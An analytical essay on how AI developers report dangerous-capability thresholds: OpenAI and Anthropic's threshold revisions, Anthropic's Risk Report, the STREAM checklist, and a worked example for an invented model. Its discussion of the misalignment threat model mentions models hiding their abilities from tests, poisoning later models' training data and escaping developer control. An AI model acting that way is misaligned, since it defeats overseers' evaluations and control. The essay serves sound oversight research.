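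This complicates the argument by Bowen and colleagues that companies should test refusals on harmless models to prepare for dangerous ones. A poor result is still a useful warning, since nothing suggests the problem will disappear by itself, but the next round of training may undo a good one, which makes it weaker evidence about the successor.

Companies can catch some of these declines with *regression testing*, trying old jailbreaks on each new model. OpenAI did this for Astra and added new automated attacks. The old jailbreaks show whether a known weakness has come back, but only new attacks can reveal weaknesses that earlier models did not have.

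## When the thresholds or the form of the report change

Anyone making a forecast about a successor assumes that the company will judge it by the same threshold as the current model. Suppose the invented company raises its threshold from 60 tasks to 75 before it tests B's successor, which solves 70. The company can then report "not crossed" for both models, although the successor solves 12 more tasks than B and would have crossed the old threshold.

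Companies have good reason to revise their thresholds, since they wrote the first ones before seeing models that came close to crossing them. But a reader comparing two reports has to check that "not crossed" means the same in both. Definitions can differ even between documents in force at the same time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

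### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would refine its thresholds later that year. It released the new version of its Preparedness Framework in April.

| Subject | Before April 2025 | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons had thresholds too | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons only |
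| Autonomy | One category, Model Autonomy | Thresholds for AI self-improvement only |
| Release | No model that presents more than a medium risk | A High model may be released with sufficient safeguards |

OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It continued to research nuclear risks, as well as models' ability to act alone for long periods or copy themselves, but without setting thresholds for them. An older report that a model had not crossed the weapons threshold therefore covers more kinds of weapons than a newer one.

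OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work, but they were still useful to readers. For example, o1-preview and o1-mini had reached Medium for weapons. Under the new wording, OpenAI would have reported only that they were below High.

The revision also changed what OpenAI must find before it releases a model it treats as High. Previously it had to rate the model, with safeguards in place, at medium or below, whereas now it has to find only that the safeguards are sufficient. Fortune (2025) contrasted the old limit on releases with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions. The difference is smaller than that contrast suggests, because the old limit also took safeguards into account. OpenAI might have released GPT-5, whose reasoning model it treated as High in biology, under either version.

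OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' policies, objects more generally to companies measuring their risk against each other's, because they could all weaken their standards together.

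OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework again before any model reached Critical. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was still preparing the next version in mid-August 2026, two weeks before it declared that Astra had reached Critical.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research several times. Until February 2026, it had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for automating entry-level research. Two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, the company published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no threshold for entry-level research, only one for much more extensive automation. Anthropic reworded the remaining threshold in April and again in July.

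| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly |

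"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one year. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective each year (9 × 9). The April and July versions also require that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose AI progress averaged 8 points a year in 2018–2024, and its fastest sustained pace was 10. Suppose also that the pace is now 13 with help from AI, but would have slowed to 6 without it.

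| Wording | Pace needed | Verdict at 13 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February | 16 (2 × 8) | Not crossed |
| April | 12 (2 × 6) | Crossed |
| July | 20 (2 × 10) | Not crossed |

The same models, doing the same work, would have crossed the threshold only between April and July.

Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification, because readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed a case like the one in the table, in which AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. It does not want to count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", because a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect runaway progress. That reason is coherent, but someone who wants to know how far AI research already depends on AI would learn more from the April wording.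 Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the latest wording harder to parse but fine.

The rewording probably didn't change any model's status. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If so, its models had not met the April condition either.

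Dropping AI R&D-4 may have mattered more. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The old policy would have required Anthropic to say whether Claude could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, which its share of the code doesn't prove. If it could, Anthropic would have had to explain how it was reducing the risk from a model that pursues goals of its own. Anthropic kept a form of that duty in version 3.0, with a separate threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage.

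### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The change made the threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another.

| | Until May 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a team with expert support and moderate resources | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
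| How much the model helps | "Significantly" | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it |
| Damage the weapon could do | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model would have crossed the April threshold but not the June one if it halved the time an expert team needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still had to recruit a leading specialist. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would have crossed only the June threshold.

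Anthropic had used the older wording in February and April. According to its changelog, it made the revision because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Thezvi accepts that the main scenario is AI replacing scarce expertise, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that route to a weapon.

A real model's status could have depended on this difference. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could save "even experts substantial time". This sounds more like significant help than like replacing a world-leading specialist. But the finding would not establish that the model had crossed the old threshold, because it does not show that the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

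### Correction or loosening?

Anthropic's October 2024 revision also changed the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own. In the first version of the policy, reaching this threshold would have triggered stricter safeguards. The revision made it a checkpoint that triggers more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, did not require the stricter safeguards.

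A company that learns that a threshold is badly placed should be able to move it. Thezvi agrees, because companies won't adopt strict rules that they can never relax. But he thinks they relax their rules too easily, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. On this view, readers can trust a company's judgement somewhat more than the exact wording of its thresholds.

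Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They point out that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic keeps a log with dated versions and usually a reason for each change. It also provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3. Readers would need one most for version 3.0, the complete rewrite, but Anthropic lists none for it.

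### From thresholds to Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to. Under the earlier policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. The policy still has thresholds, but the full protections attached to each are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It lists its own, more limited plans beside each recommendation.

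Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some cases, such as when it has a significant lead and has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The policy replaces the stricter promise with a required *Risk Report* every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds. The new form therefore includes threshold statements as part of a larger argument.

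The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Its section on *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model acts on aims or reasoning its developer would find unacceptable, shows how the argument works.

It starts with a threat model, in which an AI system deliberately does lasting damage. Anthropic lists eight routes to such damage, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping the company's control. Honest mistakes and careless code don't count. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and an unknown kind that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each kind is

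probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

A series of numbered claims, each with supporting evidence, fills in these terms. The table gives the first seven, with thezvi's verdict on each.

| Claim | Thezvi's response |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Probably true for now, though he doubts the evidence |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophic harm counts |
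| 3. Unknown, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, but finds some arguments weak |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment limited to certain situations is low | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment | Sceptical of several steps |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for widespread misalignment | Disagrees |
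| 7. The threat models cover enough | Disagrees |

The claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic raised its rating one step, from "very low" in February to "low", because it was less certain than before.

### What one claim tells a reader

Claim 1 is about whether a model could plan or do something harmful without anyone noticing. Anthropic's evidence is from tests in which its models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions.

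A threshold statement might report only that the models had not reached a dangerous level of covert ability. In the Risk Report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it could be wrong about the models' covert abilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were. Thezvi adds that a model with such abilities might recognise the tests and hide what it can do.

The formula shows how strongly expected harm depends on Claim 1. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of some unknown misalignment and 10% of the resulting harm would get past the safeguards. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the worst case. If the models can hide what they are doing, earlier tests are less reassuring and the safeguards catch less. If the two figures rise to 5% and 50% as a result, the expected harm is 2.5% of the worst case, or 25 times as much. A reader who doubts Claim 1 can see which other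 conclusions depend on it.

The reader loses a threshold fixed in advance. Claim 1 does not specify a test score at which Anthropic would have to withdraw it, and "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance to one reader and 30% to another. If the next models do better on the same tests, Anthropic can still call strong covert abilities unlikely, or drop the claim and rely on others. Thezvi complains that at several points the company concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A company can do that much more easily when its conclusions rest on a long argument than when they rest on a published cut-off.

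### The two forms together

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had reached CB-1, for known weapons, but not CB-2. Both are ordinary threshold statements, but the second refers to CB-2 as worded in May, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would have stayed below the February threshold.

The August Risk Report came out too early to cover Opus 5.5, but it described how well Anthropic had been protecting earlier models from misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported the most serious finding, which was that the biological weapons filters Anthropic first released with its models in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

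No threshold statement would have revealed this gap. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons higher than it had in February, but no higher than "low". Readers of the Opus 5.5 card who know about the gap have reason to ask where the filters run now, as well as how many attacks they stop.

The Risk Report also covered Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic reported on models only when it released them, it might never have mentioned Model 2.

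rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted another change that a verdict would have hidden. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, partly because its best tests had saturated.

Thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's Risk Report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, when OpenAI has thresholds for them. A report published every few months also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed.

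### What outsiders can check

| Question | Threshold statement | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company set its standard in advance? | Yes, if a dated version of the threshold predates the tests | Only for the thresholds it discusses, not for the overall risk |
| Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | Only if the company also publishes scores and cut-offs | Readers can examine each claim, apart from redacted evidence |
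| Did the company do what it promised? | Readers can look for the safeguards attached to the threshold | Readers can compare its practices with those in the previous report |
| Is anything missing? | The statement alone gives no sign | Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason |

Threshold statements are better for holding a company to a promise, while Risk Reports are better for finding out what the company knows, including about its own mistakes. Thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to.

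An outside expert can also examine an argument in detail. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and later updated its review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw beyond the public text: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the updated review, METR also took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

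Such reviews are mostly optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, may request one, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. Otherwise the policy requires an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions. Anthropic made that threshold harder to cross in July, which also made a compulsory review less likely.

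## Writing a report that a reader can check

METR's reviewers could ask Anthropic questions, but most readers have only the published report, so its writers have to answer readers' questions in advance. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published a checklist for doing this, called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). It covers chemical and biological weapons *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

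### How STREAM works

The eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They built on an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, and revised their draft after comments from 23 outside experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They dropped or changed criteria that reviewers thought could force companies to publish sensitive information.

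Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the company has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what a score would prove, and what a question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answers, and who or what graded the model |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version the company tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the model's ability |
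| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or what else readers can compare the score with |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and what it expects next |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. At most 23 can apply at once because some, for example, apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones.

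Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for full credit, which count only if the minimum is met. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar. For the full point, a company must also state how many times it ran the test and print the numbers instead of only drawing error bars on a chart. A company that gave the number of runs but no interval would get no points.

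All the information has to be in one document. If a benchmark's designers have published experts' scores but the model report doesn't repeat them, the company gets no credit. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from searching for the evidence. A company can replace sensitive details with an outside attestation without losing points.

"Model B did not cross the threshold" would score zero because it gives a conclusion about the model's capability but omits how that conclusion affected the company's decisions. The minimum for that criterion includes both.

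### The criteria behind a verdict

Five requirements matter most to someone judging a threshold statement.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score would prove | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reason for them, and whether the company set them before or after testing |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Which results would have led to a higher rating | Whether the company registered this in advance, in public or with a credible outsider |
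| Near-term performance | How the model might improve within 3–6 months of release, and what that would mean for the thresholds | The reasons, and roughly when a model in the same family might cross a threshold |
| Time to consider the results | Some indication of how long the safety team had before release | A rough number of days, or dates |
| Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the company dealt with them |

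McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with text from an invented report. The report sets a threshold in advance, treating a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. It uses 60% because undergraduates in scientific subjects score that, and because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more testing, so the text makes clear that the threshold is better for ruling the skill out than for confirming it.

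A cut-off for each test is not enough to show what would have changed the verdict, because companies usually run several tests and then weigh the results. In the invented report, the company tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's rating if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
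- It raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Attackers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- The threat increases greatly in four or more scenarios that the company tests internally.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards before release.

A reader can then count. This is the kind of rule that Stein-Perlman found missing from the 2025 reports.

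The forecast has to cover the model itself as well as its successor, because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the company publishes the weights, it can't take the model back, so the forecast must extend to 12–24 months.

Disagreements are the hardest item to check, because if a company wrote that nobody had disagreed, only an insider could contradict it. In the invented report, three of the eight people on the core safety team object to the verdict. One wants a higher rating as a precaution, another wants four to six more weeks of testing by attackers, and the third expects the model to improve faster than forecast. An outside panel upholds the verdict by two votes to one, and the company then shortens the time until its next tests. Readers would learn far more from these details than from the rating.

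### What STREAM does not cover

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to improve reporting, not testing. They warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe, because a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a useless benchmark. This limit matters a great deal for "not crossed" verdicts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If so, a company could comply fully with STREAM and still have no test good enough to support its verdict, though readers of its report would be able to see the problem.

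STREAM also has little on safeguards. The company has to state which ones were active during testing and how hard its testers tried to get around them, but no criterion covers how often the released model gives dangerous help.

Version 1 is not meant for exercises in which specialists attack the model, or for studies of how much a model helps novices. An appendix gives provisional advice on the novice studies. These are difficult partly because researchers need a comparison group without AI, but search engines now include AI and much of what they find is AI-written.

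STREAM says it could be extended fairly easily to cybersecurity and AI research, but benchmarks would still be only part of the evidence. OpenAI relied heavily on attacks supervised by its experts when it rated Astra Critical, and a checklist for benchmarks would miss most of what readers need to know about those attacks.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The paper covers these three because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so a low score doesn't mean a company ignored the standard.

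Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed every judgement, voted on the few they couldn't agree on, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They had all helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but they were marking companies against their own standard.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
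|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench, the best result in the report | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and WMDP, the best results in the report | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also looked for the best treatment of each criterion in the three reports. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight in full. The companies could therefore have improved their reports just by copying each other. On the virology test, for example, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

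Missing details like these can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

The o3 report shows how the format of a test can hide a trend. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader who used OpenAI's figures to forecast the next model would have concluded that progress had stopped. OpenAI could not have warned readers that its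 method differed from SecureBio's, because SecureBio had not yet published its method.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Three of these stood out:

- No report included a sample question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the name of the pathogen removed, which would reveal little to attackers or to later models in training.
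- No report described elicitation in full. Companies may fear helping attackers or competitors, in which case they could give the details to an outside body.
- No report stated which combination of results would have changed the conclusion.

A company might reasonably object to the last of these, saying that the science is too young for fixed rules and that the company needs to weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that companies publish an indicative set of results in advance without promising to follow it. If new information changes a company's interpretation, it can explain why.

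### Reporting since then

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM score for a 2026 model report. OpenAI's Astra card gives the cut-offs that Reed and colleagues wanted OpenAI to share, but it would probably still fall short on explaining what would have changed the verdict, because OpenAI uses judgement to combine the results.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses different criteria to compare eight companies, including xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. It notes that Anthropic ran its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not test for chemical risks. Both facts would help a reader interpret a threshold statement on "chemical and biological weapons".

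Reuel and colleagues reviewed AI tests of all kinds and also compared developers with outside testers. Where both reported comparable results, the outside testers gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and the developers gave none. Most of these tests are unrelated to weapons, so readers can infer little from the figures about any particular company's safety reporting.

### Building a statement about model B

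Model B, an invented example, solved 58 of 100 tasks when the cut-off was 60. Its company starts with one sentence: "Model B did not cross the threshold." The numbers added below are also invented, and some come from earlier examples.

The company first adds the cut-off: "Before testing, we decided that a score below 60 would rule the capability out." Readers now know the rule. If the company can show when it made the decision, they also know that it didn't choose the rule to suit the result. An email sent to an outside institute before testing would be enough to show this.

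The score and its interval come next: "It solved 58 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks (95% interval 48–68)." The original sentence is now hard to defend. B scored below the cut-off, but there is about a one-in-three chance that its true rate is 60% or higher. The company's rule would still allow it to write "did not cross", but an honest writer would change the opening to "We cannot rule out that Model B has crossed our threshold".

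The company may also have to change its report when it describes elicitation. If B solved 58 tasks at medium reasoning effort and 66 at the highest setting, as in an earlier example, the company should report 66. For full credit under STREAM, it has to say whether it has published the highest score it obtained under any conditions. The rest of this example assumes that 58 was B's best result, so the company can write: "We tested a version that never refuses, at its highest reasoning effort, with web search and one attempt per task. No other setting scored higher."

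A report should state the number of attempts because companies change it between reports. The online essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a mathematics test on which OpenAI took each model's most common answer to each question, using 64 attempts for o1 and eight for o3. Readers who didn't know this could mistake a change in method for a change in ability.

The most awkward addition is the human comparison, "Twenty biologists with PhDs averaged 50." If their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12, the 80th percentile is 60, so the company may have chosen its cut-off the way OpenAI chose several of Astra's. But about four-fifths of such biologists would score below that, and many of them could surely help a novice in a laboratory. A score below 60 is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help a novice.

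The company can partly defend itself by pointing out that biologists know more about their own specialities than the average suggests, and that they can look at a failed experiment, while B has only a written description. But the comparison is still a second reason not to write "did not cross". The invented report in STREAM avoids the problem by using the novices' score as the cut-off.

The company then adds a result that STREAM does not require: "In 300 attacks on the version we are releasing, six obtained dangerous help." The success rate is 2%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 4% if the attacks were independent. Since the verdict is now "cannot rule out", readers need to know what protection is left if B has the capability.

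The company's forecast has to cover both B and its successor. The successor should solve about 70 tasks if it gains 12, as in the earlier forecast. But B needs only two more to reach the threshold. The invented report in STREAM predicts that better techniques will make its model 1.3 times as good within three to four months. The same improvement would take B to 75 before its successor comes out.

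Finally, the company replaces the details it can't publish with an attestation: "We have withheld the tasks and attacks. The National AI Institute, which we did not pay, reviewed them all and agrees with our conclusion." Reports often leave out what the reviewer saw and who paid, so the attestation includes both. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the company had chosen and paid them.

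How much a company shares with the institute can vary a great deal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the company only makes assertions about its tests, including about any conflicting results. At the middle level, it adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the highest, it shares full reports, records of attacks and its analysis of the safeguards. B's institute would need the highest level to support the statement above.

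It would still do less than an auditor as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), who also assesses the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

The finished paragraph has about 150 words:

> We cannot rule out that Model B has crossed our threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. It solved 58 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks (95% interval 48–68). Before testing, we decided that a score below 60 would rule out the capability, but 58 is too close to 60 to rely on. We tested a version that never refuses, at its highest reasoning effort, with web search and one attempt per task. No other setting scored higher. Twenty biologists with PhDs averaged 50. Six of 300 attacks on the version we are releasing obtained dangerous help. Better tools could take Model B past 60 within months. We expect its successor, due in four months, to score about 70, and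 will not release it without stronger safeguards. We have withheld the tasks and attacks. The National AI Institute, which we did not pay, reviewed them all and agrees with our conclusion.

Readers may well ask why the company is releasing B before the stronger safeguards are ready, which they could not have asked if they had read only "Model B did not cross the threshold".

The paragraph belongs in the summary of a model report and would not meet STREAM by itself. The company still has to explain elsewhere who wrote and checked the answers, how long its reviewers had, and whether any of them disagreed.

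### What to add first

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also provide a three-page template. Reuel and colleagues are less optimistic about such forms, which take effort, often duplicate other documents and have not been widely adopted. A team nearing a release date may have to choose what to report, and should start with the items that take little effort and cannot wait.

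| Order | What to add | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cut-off | Minutes to write down, but the company can no longer move it unnoticed |
| 2 | Score, number of tasks and interval | Minutes, and possibly some embarrassment over a near miss |
| 3 | Elicitation | An hour or so, if the testers kept notes |
| 4 | Expected improvement and successor | A meeting, and some secrecy about release plans |
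| 5 | Safeguard result | Nothing extra if the company has tested them, otherwise perhaps several days |
| 6 | Human comparison | Minutes if someone has published one, otherwise tens of thousands of dollars |
| 7 | Outside attestation | Probably weeks, and a secure way to share the material |

The times are rough estimates. The cut-off comes first because only it loses most of its value if the company adds it after testing. The score and test conditions come next because the company already has them. A forecast also needs no new tests, and a company that doesn't want to reveal a date can write "our next major release".

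The cost of a human comparison depends on the test. In the invented report in STREAM, experts earn $200 an hour and spend an average of seven and a half minutes on each question. At those rates, B's 100 tasks would take each biologist 12.5 hours, and hiring 20 of them would cost $50,000 before any bonuses. Many public benchmarks come with human scores, though, and a team using one should move the comparison up to third place.

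An attestation takes longest because it depends on someone else. In April 2026, SecureBio had about a week to test two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported the dates and disclosed that OpenAI had switched off the biological filters. It also reported that the model beat every expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests. SecureBio follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and its own principles to keep such assessments independent. A small team can save time by letting an outside tester like SecureBio write the parts of the report that the tester knows best.

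If the score is too sensitive to publish, the attestation moves up to second place, after the cut-off, because readers have no other way to learn how close the model came to the cut-off.
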